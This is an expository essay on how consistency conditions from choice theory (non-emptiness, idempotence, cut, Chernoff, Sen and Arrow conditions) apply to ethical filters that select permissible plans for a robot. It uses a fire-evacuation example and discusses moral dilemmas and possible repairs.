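# Consistency conditions for ethical filters on an agent's plans

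## Ethical filters as choice functions

An ethical filter is a rule that takes the set of plans available to an artificial agent and returns those that count as morally permissible. A household robot might have twenty ways of clearing a kitchen, and a filter would remove the ones that leave a knife within a child's reach. Designers have to decide how the filter should behave when the set of plans changes, for example whether deleting plans it has already rejected may change which of the others it permits. Choice theorists have studied such questions since the 1950s, mostly about preferences rather than morals, and machine ethics researchers have recently begun to borrow their conditions.

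Machine ethics is the branch of AI research that tries to give machines moral theories or rules to act on. In *Computational Machine Ethics*, a survey of the field, Zhong, Song and colleagues (2025) use a scheme by the philosopher James Moor to specify which machines they mean. Some machines only have ethical effects, like the robot camel jockeys in Qatar that replaced enslaved children. Others, like cash machines, behave honestly because their programmers left them no alternative. An *explicit* ethical agent represents moral principles and computes verdicts from them, much as a chess program represents the board and works out the legal moves. Full ethical agents, such as human beings, can also justify their judgements. The survey concentrates on explicit agents, and an ethical filter is a component of such an agent.

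Many designers judge an action by its consequences, often by attaching a number to each outcome. Some consequence-based principles can be applied to one action at a time. For example, a ban on purely detrimental actions, which Zhong and colleagues include in their survey, rules out any action that has only bad effects, whatever else the agent could have done. The principle of the least bad consequence, however, requires comparing the agent's options. To tell whether a plan that breaks one window is the least bad, we need to know whether the agent also had a plan that breaks none.

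Limarga, Song and colleagues objected in *Formalisation and Evaluation of Properties for Consequentialist Machine Ethics* (2024) that work on machine ethics typically evaluates actions without considering the alternatives. Utilitarianism cannot be applied this way, because "the greatest good" is a comparison with everything else the agent could do. Alternatives also matter outside utilitarianism. A bystander who watches a child drown deserves blame if he could have swum out, and much less if all he could have done was shout.

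### Plans, menus and filters

A *plan* is a sequence of actions that the agent can carry out from the present situation. A *menu*, written X or Y, is the set of plans under consideration. A *filter* is a rule S that returns from each menu X a subset S(X), here the permissible plans. Choice theorists know the same object as a choice function or selection function. Its one built-in requirement is

S(X) ⊆ X,

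so a filter never returns a plan that was not on the menu. Lindström, in *A Semantic Approach to Nonmonotonic Reasoning*, builds this requirement and no other into his definition of a selection function, and so does the logic paper *Preferential and Preferential-discriminative Consequence relations* for its choice functions.

The requirement is very weak. A rule that permits everything meets it, as does a rule that permits nothing, or one that permits a plan on menus with an even number of members and forbids it on menus with an odd number. A filter needs to meet further conditions to behave sensibly from one menu to the next, and the conditions of choice theory are candidates.

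Limarga and colleagues set up their filters in the same way, but they restrict the menu to executable plans that reach a goal they already assume to be permissible. Their filters therefore select among ways of reaching a goal without evaluating the goal itself.

Choice theory developed mainly around a different task, picking the best option. Moulin (1985), in *Choice functions over a finite set*, studies when a choice function derives from preferences. In the simplest case, the chosen outcomes are the most preferred ones on offer. Lindström likewise reads S(X) as the set of the "best" members of X. Machine ethics also has rules of this kind. One of them, *maximising expected choiceworthiness*, is discussed in *Accounting for Context* (2026). It scores each action by several moral theories and weights each score by the agent's confidence in the theory. In the paper's example, a robot chooses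 between two rooms, and its confidence in each theory varies with the room. For the left room, it has confidence 0.2 in a utilitarian theory, which gives the room a score of 1, and 0.8 in a duty-based theory, which gives it 0, so the total is 0.2. For the right room, the total is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 3 = 1.2, so the robot goes right. This calculation ranks the rooms without settling whether going left would have been wrong.

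A filter for permissible plans answers that second question, but it may not narrow the options to a single plan. De Bock and De Cooman (2019), in *Interpreting, axiomatising and representing coherent choice functions in terms of desirability*, similarly note that a choice function used under uncertainty makes no decision between the options when it returns several. An agent with three permissible plans still needs another rule to choose one, such as taking the quickest. A filter may also return no plans. Limarga and colleagues contrast their work in this respect with ordinary planning, where a method usually returns at least one plan that reaches the goal.

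Philosophers have described moral theories in the same form. Dietrich and List (2017), in *What Matters and How it Matters*, show that two parameters can represent any moral theory within a very large class: which properties of the options matter in a given context, and how they matter. Their slides for a talk that year start from a "rightness function", which maps each context in which a human or robot must act to the set of actions permissible there.

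A designer may decide that only the best plans are permissible, so picking the best is one kind of filter. But a condition that makes sense for picking the best may not be justified for permissibility in general. For example, a finite, ranked list of plans always has at least one at the top, but it may not contain a decent one.

### From choice theory to machine ethics

The conditions reached machine ethics through logic. Herman Chernoff stated one of them in 1954, Kenneth Arrow and Amartya Sen added others in work on preference and social choice, and Moulin published a summary of existing results in 1985. The philosopher Sten Lindström then applied the conditions to inference that new information can overturn, in a paper drafted by 1991, circulated as a preprint in 1994 and published in the journal *Theoria* in 2022. For example, one may plausibly infer that someone is a pacifist from learning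 that he is a Quaker, but not from learning that he is a Quaker and a Republican. Lindström proposed that a conclusion follows, in this looser sense, when it holds in all the best states among those in which the premises hold. A further premise shrinks the set of states, so conditions on how a selection behaves in smaller sets become conditions on which conclusions survive new information. In 2024, Limarga and colleagues took seven of Lindström's conditions, replaced states with plans, and read "selected" as "ethically permissible". They believe that theirs was the first work in machine ethics to take this approach.

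They were responding to what they saw as a flaw in most studies, which formalise a moral principle from the researchers' intuitions alone and offer no formal way to compare one formalisation with another. Conditions that a filter either meets or fails make such a comparison possible. Others have felt a similar need. Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, ask what properties a machine ethics system should have, and remark that dilemmas without an agreed solution complicate the answer. Abramowitz and Mattei (2025), in *Axiomatic Choice*, propose a general framework in which formal statements about decisions, including ethical constraints, are used both to make decisions and to evaluate them.

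### The fire robot

Limarga and colleagues illustrate their filters with a robot in a building full of employees. A fire has just started on the top floor. The robot can put the fire out (*extinguish*), help the employees out until everyone is safe (*evacuate*), or trigger the alarm and ring the fire department (*call*). It can also do several of these in sequence. Employees who do not leave immediately will suffer injuries, and the damage to the building grows while the fire burns.

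Three actions, each used at most once, give fifteen sequences: three of length one, six of length two and six of length three. Each action starts five of them. The plan [evacuate, call] differs from [call, evacuate] because in the second, people get hurt while the robot is on the telephone. The filters depend only on a plan's final state, but that state includes the injuries and the damage, so the order of the actions still matters.

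### Five filters

Two of the five filters rest on a measure of goodness. Write g(p) for the goodness of the state in which plan p ends.

**Utilitarianism** permits the plans that end in the best state any plan on the menu can reach:

S(X) = {p ∈ X : g(p) ≥ g(q) for every q ∈ X}.

**Hedonism** permits every plan that leaves things better than they are now. With ∅ for the empty plan, which changes nothing,

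S(X) = {p ∈ X : g(p) > g(∅)}.

The name is unusual for this rule, since hedonism in philosophy is normally the view that pleasure alone is good. Limarga and colleagues trace this form of evaluation to *A Declarative Modular Framework for Representing and Applying Ethical Principles* (Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia, 2017). The rule compares each plan only with the present, whereas utilitarianism compares each plan with the others on the menu.

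The remaining filters need only a list of harms, not a scale of goodness. Harms are statements that the designer marks as harmful, such as "an employee has an injury". The list doesn't distinguish degrees of harm, which Limarga and colleagues leave to later work.

**No New Harm** looks at the harms that do not hold now. It permits p if each of these harms either fails to hold after p or holds after every plan on the menu:

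The filter S keeps a plan p from a set of plans X if every harm that holds after p but does not hold now also holds after every other plan in X: S(X) = {p ∈ X : for every harm φ that does not hold now, φ does not hold after p, or φ holds after every q ∈ X}.

Under the last clause, unavoidable harms do not rule out a plan. **Remove Harm** has the same formula with "that holds now" in place of "that does not hold now", so a plan must remove every existing harm that some plan on the menu would remove. **Harm Avoidance** applies the test to every harm on the list, whether or not it holds now, so it permits exactly the plans that both No New Harm and Remove Harm permit.

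A small rearrangement puts these three formulas into a form that is much easier to work with. Call a harm relevant if the filter in question looks at it, and write h(p) for the set of relevant harms that hold after p. The formula permits p when, for every relevant φ, either φ is not in h(p) or φ is in h(q) for every q ∈ X. That is the same as saying that any φ in h(p) is also in h(q) for every q ∈ X. Hence

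p ∈ S(X) if and only if p ∈ X and h(p) ⊆ h(q) for every q ∈ X.

A harm filter thus permits exactly the plans whose relevant harms all occur in every alternative. If p and r are both permissible, then h(p) ⊆ h(r) and h(r) ⊆ h(p), so both plans leave the same relevant harms, namely those that no plan on the menu avoids. The filter compares harms by set inclusion rather than by number. Suppose one plan leaves a broken window and the only alternative leaves five injured people but no broken window. Neither set of harms contains the other, so the filter rejects both plans.

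This makes the harm filters stricter than one remark by Limarga and colleagues suggests. They contrast social choice, which selects the best alternatives, with their harm filters, which permit all the plans that reduce harm "in the relevant sense". But under their formulas, a plan that removes nine harms does not pass if it leaves a tenth that some other plan would have removed.

Limarga and colleagues ran the example with different priorities. To put safety first, they measured goodness by the number of uninjured employees at the end and listed injury as the harm. To put the building first, they listed the fire damage instead, though only for the three harm filters.

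| Filter | Safety first | Damage first |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | the five plans that start with *evacuate* | no output published |
| Hedonism | no plan | no output published |
| No New Harm | the five plans that start with *evacuate* | every plan |
| Remove Harm | every plan | the five plans that start with *extinguish* |
| Harm Avoidance | the five plans that start with *evacuate* | the five plans that start with *extinguish* |

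The containment test explains the lower three rows. When safety comes first, injury is the only harm, and nobody is injured yet. No harm is therefore relevant to Remove Harm, so h(p) is empty for every plan and every plan passes. For No New Harm, h(p) is empty if the robot evacuates at once and contains injury otherwise, so only the five plans that start with *evacuate* pass. When damage comes first, the two filters' results swap, which fits a harm that is present from the start and that only immediate firefighting removes. When injury and damage are both harms and rank equally, Harm Avoidance permits no plans.

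Hedonism permits nothing under the safety measure for a simpler reason. Everyone is unhurt at the start, and no plan can improve on that.

Limarga and colleagues tried two ways of taking the building into account under Utilitarianism. The first was a single score that combined a penalty for injuries with a reward for putting out the fire. It permitted four plans: [evacuate, extinguish] and [extinguish, evacuate], each with or without a call at the end. The researchers were uneasy about this score because it presupposes an exchange rate between injured people and burnt floors. The second applied the safety measure first and then the building measure to the remaining plans, which left [evacuate, extinguish] and [evacuate, extinguish, call]. Hedonism permitted no plans in either version. This is surprising for the combined score, since it rewards putting out the fire. The numbers needed to explain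 it are not in the printed paper, which refers readers to an online supplement for the complete formalisation.

### Non-emptiness, idempotence and cut in plain words

*Non-emptiness* requires that if the menu X contains at least one plan, the set of permitted plans S(X) does too. Lindström calls this consistency preservation. In his logical setting, an empty selection means that a reasoner draws contradictory conclusions from consistent premises.

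*Idempotence*, which Lindström calls iteration, requires the filter to return all the permissible plans when it is run again with those plans as the menu: S(S(X)) = S(X). The second pass cannot add a plan, because a filter returns only plans on its menu, so the condition rules out only the case where a plan passes the first time and fails the second.

*Cut* applies when an agent discards rejected plans, as when the robot deletes some of them from its memory. Let Y be a menu that keeps every permissible plan from X and drops any number of the rejected ones, so that S(X) ⊆ Y ⊆ X. Cut requires S(X) ⊆ S(Y), so every plan that is permissible on X remains permissible on Y. A rejected plan that remains in Y may become permissible there without violating cut.

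## Must some plan always be permitted?

A filter that rejects every plan on every menu meets six of the seven conditions that Limarga and colleagues took from Lindström. It is idempotent, for example, because a second pass over an empty menu returns nothing again. Only non-emptiness rules such a filter out:

if X ≠ ∅, then S(X) ≠ ∅.

A *dilemma* is a non-empty menu from which the filter permits nothing, so a filter meets the condition if it never produces a dilemma.

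The condition is easy to defend for choice, since someone who must pick from terrible options can still pick the least terrible. Limarga and colleagues find it less compelling for permissibility, because all the available plans may be wrong. Moral philosophers disagree about whether that can happen.

### Why something should always be permissible

The case for non-emptiness rests on four premises:

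1. The menu covers everything the agent can do, including nothing at all, so the agent will carry out one of its plans.
2. If the filter rejects a plan, the agent ought not to carry it out.
3. If the agent ought to avoid one plan and ought to avoid another, it ought to avoid both.
4. If the agent ought to do something, it can do it.

Suppose the filter rejects every plan. By the second premise, the agent ought to avoid each of them, and by the third, it ought to avoid them all. The fourth premise then implies that it can avoid them all, which contradicts the first premise. So at least one plan must be permissible.

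For planning agents, the first premise often fails. Limarga and colleagues use menus that contain only plans that reach a given goal, so doing nothing is normally not an option on them. If every route to a customer's door crosses a flower bed, a filter can reject all of a delivery robot's routes without requiring the impossible, because the robot can leave the parcel undelivered. When a filter rejects every plan on such a menu, it may just mean that the agent should give up the goal. Philosophers would call this a moral dilemma only if the menu covered everything the robot could do.

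The third premise is called the agglomeration principle, and the fourth "ought implies can". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* uses both in a parallel argument about an agent with two obligations that it cannot fulfil together. Some defenders of dilemmas, such as E. J. Lemmon, rejected "ought implies can". Bernard Williams instead rejected agglomeration in a 1965 essay. The fire robot shows the appeal of his position. It can prevent the injuries, and it can prevent the fire damage, so it can meet either requirement alone. The demand is impossible only when we combine the two. Beirlaen, in *Ethical Consistency and the Logic of Ought*, defends Williams's account of moral conflict but thinks that rejecting every use of agglomeration is too crude, and proposes applying the rule subject to "ought implies can".

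A different argument for non-emptiness relies on neither principle. Suppose the menu contains only p and q, and both are forbidden. The agent ought to avoid p, and avoiding p means doing q, so it ought to do q, which is forbidden. Von Wright (1957), in *Deontic Logic*, reasoned similarly when he asked whether it would be illogical to forbid someone to act in any way. Ordinary language seemed at first to give no clear answer, but he then noticed that such a ban would make the same act both obligatory and forbidden, which he thought we would refuse to say of any act. He therefore adopted a "Principle of Permission", under which either an act or its negation is always permissible.

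The argument depends on what "obligatory" means. Vallentyne (1992), in *Moral Dilemmas and Comparative Conceptions of Morality*, calls an action weakly obligatory if no alternative to it is permissible, and strongly obligatory if the action itself is also permissible. In a dilemma, every plan is weakly obligatory but none is strongly obligatory. Von Wright defines an obligatory act as one whose negation is forbidden, which is the weak sense. In that sense, it is odd but not contradictory to call a plan in a dilemma both obligatory and forbidden.

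### The case for dilemmas

Vallentyne gives the example of a club whose rules absolutely prohibit breaking a promise. A member who makes two conflicting promises may have no permissible option. The rules are harsh but coherent. Morality, unlike the club's rules, may always leave a permissible option, but Vallentyne insists that this needs to be established rather than assumed.

The member brought the problem on herself, and some philosophers who otherwise reject moral dilemmas accept those that arise from an agent's own wrongdoing. Others, including Thomas Hill, hold that morality must tell people how to act rightly from now on, whatever they did before. An ethical filter has the task that Hill assigns to morality, because it evaluates plans from the present situation.

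In *Two types of moral dilemmas*, Vallentyne (1989) separates *obligation dilemmas*, in which more than one action is obligatory, from *prohibition dilemmas*, in which no feasible action is permissible. He argues that the case against the possibility of obligation dilemmas is much stronger than the case against prohibition dilemmas. A filter that rejects every feasible plan presents the agent with a prohibition dilemma, so the weaker case is the relevant one.

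The standard example comes from William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice*. A guard in a Nazi concentration camp tells Sophie to choose which of her two children will die, and adds that both will die if she refuses. She can refuse, but that is the worst option. Ranking moral rules by importance doesn't help, because the same rule protects both children. Opponents of dilemmas reply that her duty is disjunctive, meaning that she must save one child or the other and does no wrong whichever she saves. People reason this way about charity, where a donor who can afford only one meaningful gift does no wrong by passing over other worthy causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some philosophers find the reply less plausible for prohibition dilemmas than for obligation dilemmas.

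Williams and Ruth Barcan Marcus also appealed to the feelings that follow such choices. Sophie will feel guilty whichever child she saves, and we would think less of her if she did not. If guilt is appropriate only after wrongdoing, then she does wrong either way. But an army medic who saves a soldier's life by amputating a leg with too little anaesthetic will also feel terrible, and she has done nothing wrong. Insisting that Sophie's feeling is properly guilt rather than intense regret assumes that she did wrong, which is the point in dispute. The argument therefore doesn't establish that dilemmas exist, though even a permissible plan can leave the agent with something to make up for.

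Marcus also argued that rules can produce dilemmas without being inconsistent. On her definition, a set of rules is consistent if there is some possible world in which people can obey all of them in all circumstances. The fire robot's two requirements pass this test, since there could be a world in which every building has sprinklers that put fires out at once. So a designer can't show that the filter will always permit some plan just by showing that the norms are consistent in Marcus's sense. The designer must show that every menu contains a permissible plan, including the menus the robot meets in buildings without sprinklers.

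Vallentyne argues that the disagreement is mainly about what makes an action good enough. Some action always meets a comparative standard, such as being at least as good as half of the alternatives, but there may be none that meets a non-comparative standard, such as breaking no promises. He concludes that nobody can settle the question in a morally neutral way, because it concerns the content of the correct moral norms. This seems right, and it implies that non-emptiness is a moral commitment that a designer cannot justify by logic alone.

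### The robot's dilemma

Harm Avoidance leads to a dilemma in the fire example when injury and fire damage both count as harms. The published results imply that, of the fifteen plans, the five that start with *evacuate* leave fire damage, the five that start with *extinguish* leave injury, and the five that start with *call* leave both.

By the containment test from the previous section, a harm filter permits a plan if and only if every relevant harm the plan leaves is also left by every other plan on the menu. The filter therefore permits no plan, creating a dilemma, whenever no single plan avoids every avoidable harm. This happens in the fire because every plan leaves some harm, but evacuating first and extinguishing first leave no harm in common. Sophie faces the same kind of dilemma because saving either child leaves the other to die, refusing leaves both to die, and neither death occurs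 under all three options.

A more detailed list of harms would not necessarily help. Under the present list, [evacuate] and [evacuate, extinguish] count as equally harmful, although less of the building burns under the longer plan. A designer could list "the top floor is damaged" and "the whole building is damaged" as separate harms. But the filter would still permit no plan as long as evacuating first leaves the top floor damaged and extinguishing first leaves someone injured.

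### Plans submitted alone

Non-emptiness has an unwelcome consequence for agents that consider one plan at a time. For any plan p, S({p}) is a subset of {p}. If the filter is never empty, S({p}) must contain something, and p is the only candidate, so

S({p}) = {p}.

A filter that always approves at least one plan must therefore approve any plan that is the only one it is given. Suppose the robot's planner stops searching as soon as it finds one plan, and that plan is [call]. Utilitarianism approves it as the best plan available, although people get hurt while the robot is on the telephone.

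The three harm filters have the same weakness, even though they can reject every plan on a larger menu. They exempt unavoidable harms, so they approve any plan that is alone on the menu. If p is the only plan, every harm it leaves is one that "every plan" leaves, and h(p) ⊆ h(p) holds trivially. With both harms on the list, Harm Avoidance rejects all fifteen plans when they arrive together and approves all fifteen when they arrive separately. A fast planner that looks for only one solution could therefore get any plan approved, even if it wasn't designed to evade the filter. Of the five filters, only Hedonism can reject a lone candidate, because it compares the plan with the present state of the world.

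It might seem safer, then, to judge every plan by a fixed standard and ignore the alternatives. Such a filter has a set P of acceptable plans, and S(X) = X ∩ P for every menu X. But if the filter is also never empty, then S({p}) = {p} for every plan p, so every p belongs to P. It follows that

S(X) = X for every X.

A filter that evaluates each plan independently of the alternatives, and permits at least one plan on every menu, must permit every plan. If a fixed standard rejects even one plan, the menu that contains only that plan is a dilemma, because no plan on it is permitted.

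This result raises a difficulty for a common aim in machine ethics. In *Towards a Framework Combining Machine Ethics and Machine Explainability*, Baum, Hermanns and Speith (2019) argue that people want hard guarantees from autonomous systems, including actions that are forbidden in advance. "Never leave an employee injured" would be such a guarantee. If it applies whatever the alternatives are, the filter must reject every plan when all the plans on the menu leave an employee injured. The designer can exempt unavoidable injuries, but then whether the filter permits a plan depends on which other plans the planner happened to find.

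A filter that always permits at least one plan and sometimes rejects one must therefore compare plans. Comparing plans isn't sufficient, as the harm filters show. There are at least three ways to repair those filters.

### Keeping a safe default on the menu

One repair is to include doing nothing as an option on every menu. If the filter always permits inaction, it permits at least one plan on every menu it receives. The result about fixed standards does not apply, because its proof uses menus that contain a single, possibly dreadful plan, and the agent no longer faces such menus.

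For No New Harm, as Limarga and colleagues formalise it, the repair works. The empty plan ∅ ends in the present state, so it brings about no new harm. Its set of relevant harms, h(∅), is therefore empty, and the filter always permits it. But including ∅ also changes the filter's verdicts on other plans. Another plan p now passes only if h(p) ⊆ h(∅) = ∅, that is, only if it brings about no new harm. The exemption for unavoidable harms never applies, because doing nothing avoids every new harm. No New Harm thus becomes a fixed standard that doesn't depend on which other plans are available. The filter also no longer approves a plan just because it is the only other candidate, so it now compares [call] with ∅ and rejects it.

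The repair does nothing for the other filters that need one:

- **Hedonism** never permits the empty plan, since passing would require g(∅) > g(∅).
- **Remove Harm** permits the empty plan only if no plan on the menu removes any existing harm. In that case the other plans pass too, so the default never rescues an empty result.
- **Harm Avoidance** still returns nothing in the fire. The empty plan leaves the fire damage, extinguishing first leaves an injury, and they have no harm in common.

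A more serious problem is that the empty plan, ∅, takes no time, so when it ends the building is on fire but nobody is hurt yet. If a robot actually stood still, it would find injured employees a few minutes later. When ∅ is an available plan, No New Harm permits doing nothing as well as the five plans that start with *evacuate*, which is a bad verdict. Even Utilitarianism permits doing nothing if goodness is the number of uninjured employees, because everyone is still uninjured when the empty plan ends.

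The designer could replace ∅ with an action *wait*, whose effects include the injuries and the damage. No New Harm would then reject waiting as long as evacuation is possible. But dropping the unrealistic assumption about ∅ also removes the guarantee that some plan is always permitted. If one plan causes a flood, another causes a power cut and waiting allows both, No New Harm permits none of the three. How safe a default is depends on the situation, so waiting works better as a default for a parked car than for a robot in a fire.

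There is also a philosophical reason to doubt that some plan must always be permitted. *The Moral Theory Behind Moral Dilemmas* suggests that the question of whether there can be an absolute prohibition on *allowing* something to happen could settle the whole debate. If morality absolutely forbids only things that agents do, an agent can always comply by doing nothing, but if it also absolutely forbids allowing certain things, doing nothing may be forbidden too. Anyone who thinks a robot must not stand by while people burn therefore has reason not to treat inaction as permissible by default.

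### Counting or weighing harms

A second repair ranks the plans by the number of harms they leave and permits those with the fewest. In the fire example, the ten plans that start with *evacuate* or *extinguish* leave one harm each, and the five that start with *call* leave two, so the filter permits only the first ten. It permits Sophie to save either child but not to refuse to choose.

Counting never produces a dilemma, since some plan on any non-empty menu has the lowest count. It also permits the same plans as the harm filter on every menu that is not a dilemma for the harm filter. If the harm filter permits a plan o, then h(o) is contained in every other plan's set of harms. So no plan leaves fewer harms than o, and any plan that leaves equally many must leave exactly the same ones, so the harm filter permits it too.

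Counting harms is a problem because the result depends on how the designer words the list. If the designer splits "fire damage" into "the carpet is burnt" and "the ceiling is burnt", evacuating first leaves two harms and extinguishing first still leaves one. The robot must now extinguish the fire first while people get hurt, although nothing about the fire has changed.

Weights can correct this. If injury has weight 5 and fire damage has weight 1, only the plans that start with *evacuate* have the lowest total, and dividing the damage into two harms of weight ½ makes no difference. But then the designer needs the exchange rate between people and buildings that made Limarga and colleagues uneasy about a combined score. A weighted count is Utilitarianism with goodness measured as the negative of the harms' total weight, so it has that filter's good formal behaviour but also needs numbers.

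Dennis and Fisher describe an ordering that needs less information. They built an ethical reasoner for an uncrewed aircraft, and the reasoner must select some plan in any situation. It favours plans with the fewest and least grave violations of ethical principles. In an emergency landing, harming people was the gravest violation, followed by harming animals, damaging the aircraft and damaging property. The options included a field with people in it, an empty public road and an empty field. They used model checking, which searches all the cases a program can meet, to confirm that the aircraft would land on the road only if no empty field was available. Landing on the road risks damaging infrastructure, so a filter that forbade any violation would have permitted no plan when the only options were the road and the field with people in it.

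This kind of filter can't guarantee that the agent will never break a given rule, but it still allows a weaker guarantee. For example, Dennis and Fisher's group verified that a robot in another system, which applied Asimov's laws of robotics, chose a task violating the third law (that it must protect itself) only if every other task violated the first or second law.

### Permitting maximal plans

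The third repair keeps the original comparison between plans but changes the standard a plan has to meet. A plan is *optimal* if it is at least as good as every plan on the menu, and *maximal* if no plan on the menu is strictly better. Parent and Benzmüller (2024), in *Conditional normative reasoning as a fragment of HOL*, define both terms the same way for possible worlds, and note that every optimal element is maximal but that the two notions coincide only if every pair of elements can be compared. Amartya Sen examined the distinction for choice in a 1997 paper. The distinction matters most when an agent cannot compare some of its plans, because there may then be several maximal plans but no optimal one.

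The harm filters have exactly this problem. Say that p is at least as good as q if h(p) ⊆ h(q). The containment test then permits p if it is at least as good as every plan on the menu, so the harm filters permit the optimal plans of a ranking with many gaps. Evacuating first and extinguishing first are one such gap, because neither leaves a subset of the other's harms. The repaired filter permits the maximal plans instead:

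M(X) = {p ∈ X : there is no q ∈ X with h(q) ⊊ h(p)}.

In the fire, M permits the ten plans that start with *evacuate* or *extinguish*. It rejects the five that start with *call* because their harms include all the harms that the other plans leave, and more.

M is never empty on a non-empty menu if the list of harms is finite. A plan with the fewest relevant harms is always maximal, because any plan whose relevant harms formed a strict subset of that plan's would have fewer. Like counting, M changes nothing outside dilemmas. If o is optimal and p is maximal, then h(o) ⊆ h(p), and the inclusion cannot be strict, so h(p) = h(o) and p is optimal too.

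Unlike counting, M doesn't depend on whether the designer lists fire damage as one harm or two. But it can't compare some plans that most people would find easy to compare. For example, M permits both plans in the earlier choice between a broken window and five injured people.

M also loses some of the conditions that a ranking without gaps would guarantee. It keeps two of them:

- **Chernoff's condition** (a permitted plan stays permitted in smaller menus that contain it). If no plan in X is strictly better than p, no plan in a subset of X is.
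- **Aizerman's condition** (discarding rejected plans makes no other plan permitted). Suppose M rejects p on X. Among the plans in X that are strictly better than p, take one with the fewest harms. It is maximal in X, so it survives when the agent discards rejected plans, and it still rules out p.

The other two, Sen's condition and Arrow's condition, fail. To see this, suppose that the robot can also put out the fire by breaking down a door it could have opened. Take three plans:

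| Plan | Harms left |
|---|---|
| *evacuate* | fire damage |
| *extinguish* | injury |
| *break in and extinguish* | injury, broken door |

On the menu of all three plans, M permits *evacuate* and *extinguish*. It rejects *break in and extinguish*, which does everything that *extinguish* does but also ruins a door. Removing *extinguish* leaves two plans that are not comparable, so M permits both. This violates Arrow's condition, which requires the smaller menu to keep exactly the permitted plans that are still available, here *evacuate* alone. It also violates Sen's condition. M permits *evacuate* on both menus, so any plan it permits on their overlap, here the smaller menu, should be permitted on both, but M rejects *break in and extinguish* on the larger one.

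This does not seem to be a moral fault. Breaking the door was wrong because the robot could have opened it, and that objection no longer applies when it can't. Giving up Arrow's condition seems reasonable for a filter that always returns a plan without needing weights.

The three repairs lead to quite different verdicts when injury and fire damage are both on the list of harms:

| Filter | Permitted when all fifteen plans arrive together | Permitted when [call] arrives alone |
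|---|---|---|
| Harm Avoidance | nothing | [call] |
| Harm Avoidance, with ∅ added | nothing | ∅ |
| No New Harm, with ∅ added | the five plans that start with *evacuate*, and ∅ | ∅ |
| Fewest harms | the ten plans that start with *evacuate* or *extinguish* | [call] |
| Least total weight, injury heavier | the five plans that start with *evacuate* | [call] |
| Maximal plans | the ten plans that start with *evacuate* or *extinguish* | [call] |

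Neither counting nor maximality protects against a plan submitted alone, and by the earlier result, no filter that always permits at least one plan can do so. The protection has to come from the planner, for instance through a rule that it must submit several plans or include a realistic version of waiting.

A filter that uses a numerical scale can also permit nothing when the agent has infinitely many plans. If the plans are p₁, p₂, p₃ and so on, with g(pₙ) = 1 − 1/n, each plan is worse than the next, so none is optimal or maximal and utilitarianism permits none of them. Logicians call the assumption that there is always a best option the limit assumption, and Parent and Benzmüller note that some consider it controversial. A robot that uses each of three actions at most once does not face the problem, because it has finitely many plans.

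### What the agent does with an empty result

A designer who accepts dilemmas has to decide what the agent does when the filter permits no plan. Some programs will go wrong before they carry out that decision. In the logic that Parent and Benzmüller study, something is obligatory if it holds in all the best worlds, so if there are no best worlds, everything is obligatory, including contradictory requirements. Likewise, a robot that derives its duties from what all its permissible plans have in common would conclude in a dilemma that it must evacuate and that it must not. The program should therefore check that at least one plan is permitted before it derives any duties.

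When the filter rules out every plan, the simplest response is to halt. Baum and colleagues describe a sequence in which a "deontic filter" removes impermissible options, a second step keeps those that best serve the agent's goal, and a third picks one of these at random. If the filter removes every option, the later steps have nothing to choose from. Baum and colleagues conclude that a system which must act permissibly and never stop operating needs principles that never jointly rule out every option. They set aside what to do when principles do conflict in this way, though in a footnote they suggest a more permissive filter that accepts any option that at least one of the top-ranked principles permits.

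Halting can do harm, as a smart home built by Dennis and Fisher's group shows. The house was supposed to evacuate its occupants in a fire at night, which meant turning on the lights so they could see the way out. Its ethical reasoner used the principle of double effect, which forbids using a bad effect as the means to a good one. The designers had given lighting a value of −1 for the electricity it uses, and the occupants' safety a value of +10. Because the lights were a means to the evacuation, the reasoner ruled out the evacuation.

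In the simplified model that Dennis and Fisher publish, the house seems to have no permissible option. Their version of the principle also requires an action's consequences to have a positive total value. Doing nothing and attempting an evacuation in the dark both leave everyone inside, for a total of 0. Turning on the lights without evacuating gives −1. Turning on the lights and evacuating gives +9 but breaks the rule about means. The house should obviously turn on the lights, so hardly anyone would call this a moral dilemma. An empty result can come from a mistake in the formalisation, which is a good reason to report it to someone who can correct it.

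Asking a person is the natural response when there is time. A delivery robot that finds every route forbidden can send a message and wait with little harm. The fire robot can do this less easily, because the employees get hurt while it waits for an answer. For such an agent, the filter should treat asking as another plan and compare its consequences with those of the others.

If the agent can neither halt safely nor wait for an answer, it has to take the lesser evil. Filters based on counting, weighing or maximality do this automatically and never return an empty result, so nobody learns that there was a conflict. It is better to run the original harm filter first and use the maximal plans only if it returns nothing. The two filters agree on every menu that is not a dilemma, so this permits the same plans as the maximal filter alone, but it also lets the agent detect dilemmas. The agent can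 then alert its operators while it acts and record h(p), the harms that its chosen plan leaves. The record would show who is owed an explanation or compensation, which people often owe even when they chose rightly.

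## Idempotence and cut: filtering twice and discarding rejected plans

An agent may run its ethical filter more than once before it acts. A planner might filter plans as it generates them, and a separate safety module might filter the permitted ones again just before the robot moves. Idempotence requires the second check to agree with the first:

S(S(X)) = S(X).

Suppose a designer thinks that demanding the best plan is too strict, and decides to permit any plan that is at least as good as the average. With g(p) for the score of plan p,

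S(X) = {p ∈ X : g(p) is at least the mean score on X}.

Suppose a filter permits only plans that score at least the mean of the plans it is given. If four plans score 1, 2, 3 and 6, the mean is 3, so the filter permits the plans that score 3 and 6. The mean of those two is 4.5, so a second pass permits only the plan that scores 6. Whether a robot may carry out the plan that scores 3 therefore depends on whether it filters once or twice, although the plan's consequences are the same either way.

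If the scores are 1, 7, 9 and 10, each pass removes just one plan, and the plan that scores 9 passes two checks before it fails the third. On a finite menu, repeating this filter enough times always gives the same result as Utilitarianism, the strict standard it was meant to relax. Unless all the scores are equal, the lowest is below the mean, so each pass removes at least one plan. The highest score is never below the mean, so the best plans always survive, and the process stops when only they are left.

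The standard from the discussion of dilemmas, being at least as good as half of the alternatives, gives the same result. On the menu with scores 1, 2, 3 and 6, it permits the top two plans on the first pass and only the top one on the second.

Any filter can be made idempotent by running it until the result stops changing, which must happen eventually if the menu is finite. But this can produce a filter that nobody wanted. For example, repeating a rule that always removes the riskiest plan will eventually remove every plan.

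A better repair for the average-score filter is to compute the mean once, on the original menu, and keep it as a fixed threshold. In the first example the threshold stays at 3, so the plan that scores 3 passes every later check. This also fits the designer's intent to average over everything the robot can do, which still includes the rejected plans that score 1 and 2.

### Why idempotence is a weak condition

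Any filter that returns exactly one plan from every non-empty menu is idempotent. If S(X) = {p}, the second pass receives only p and must return it, because the filter always returns a plan.

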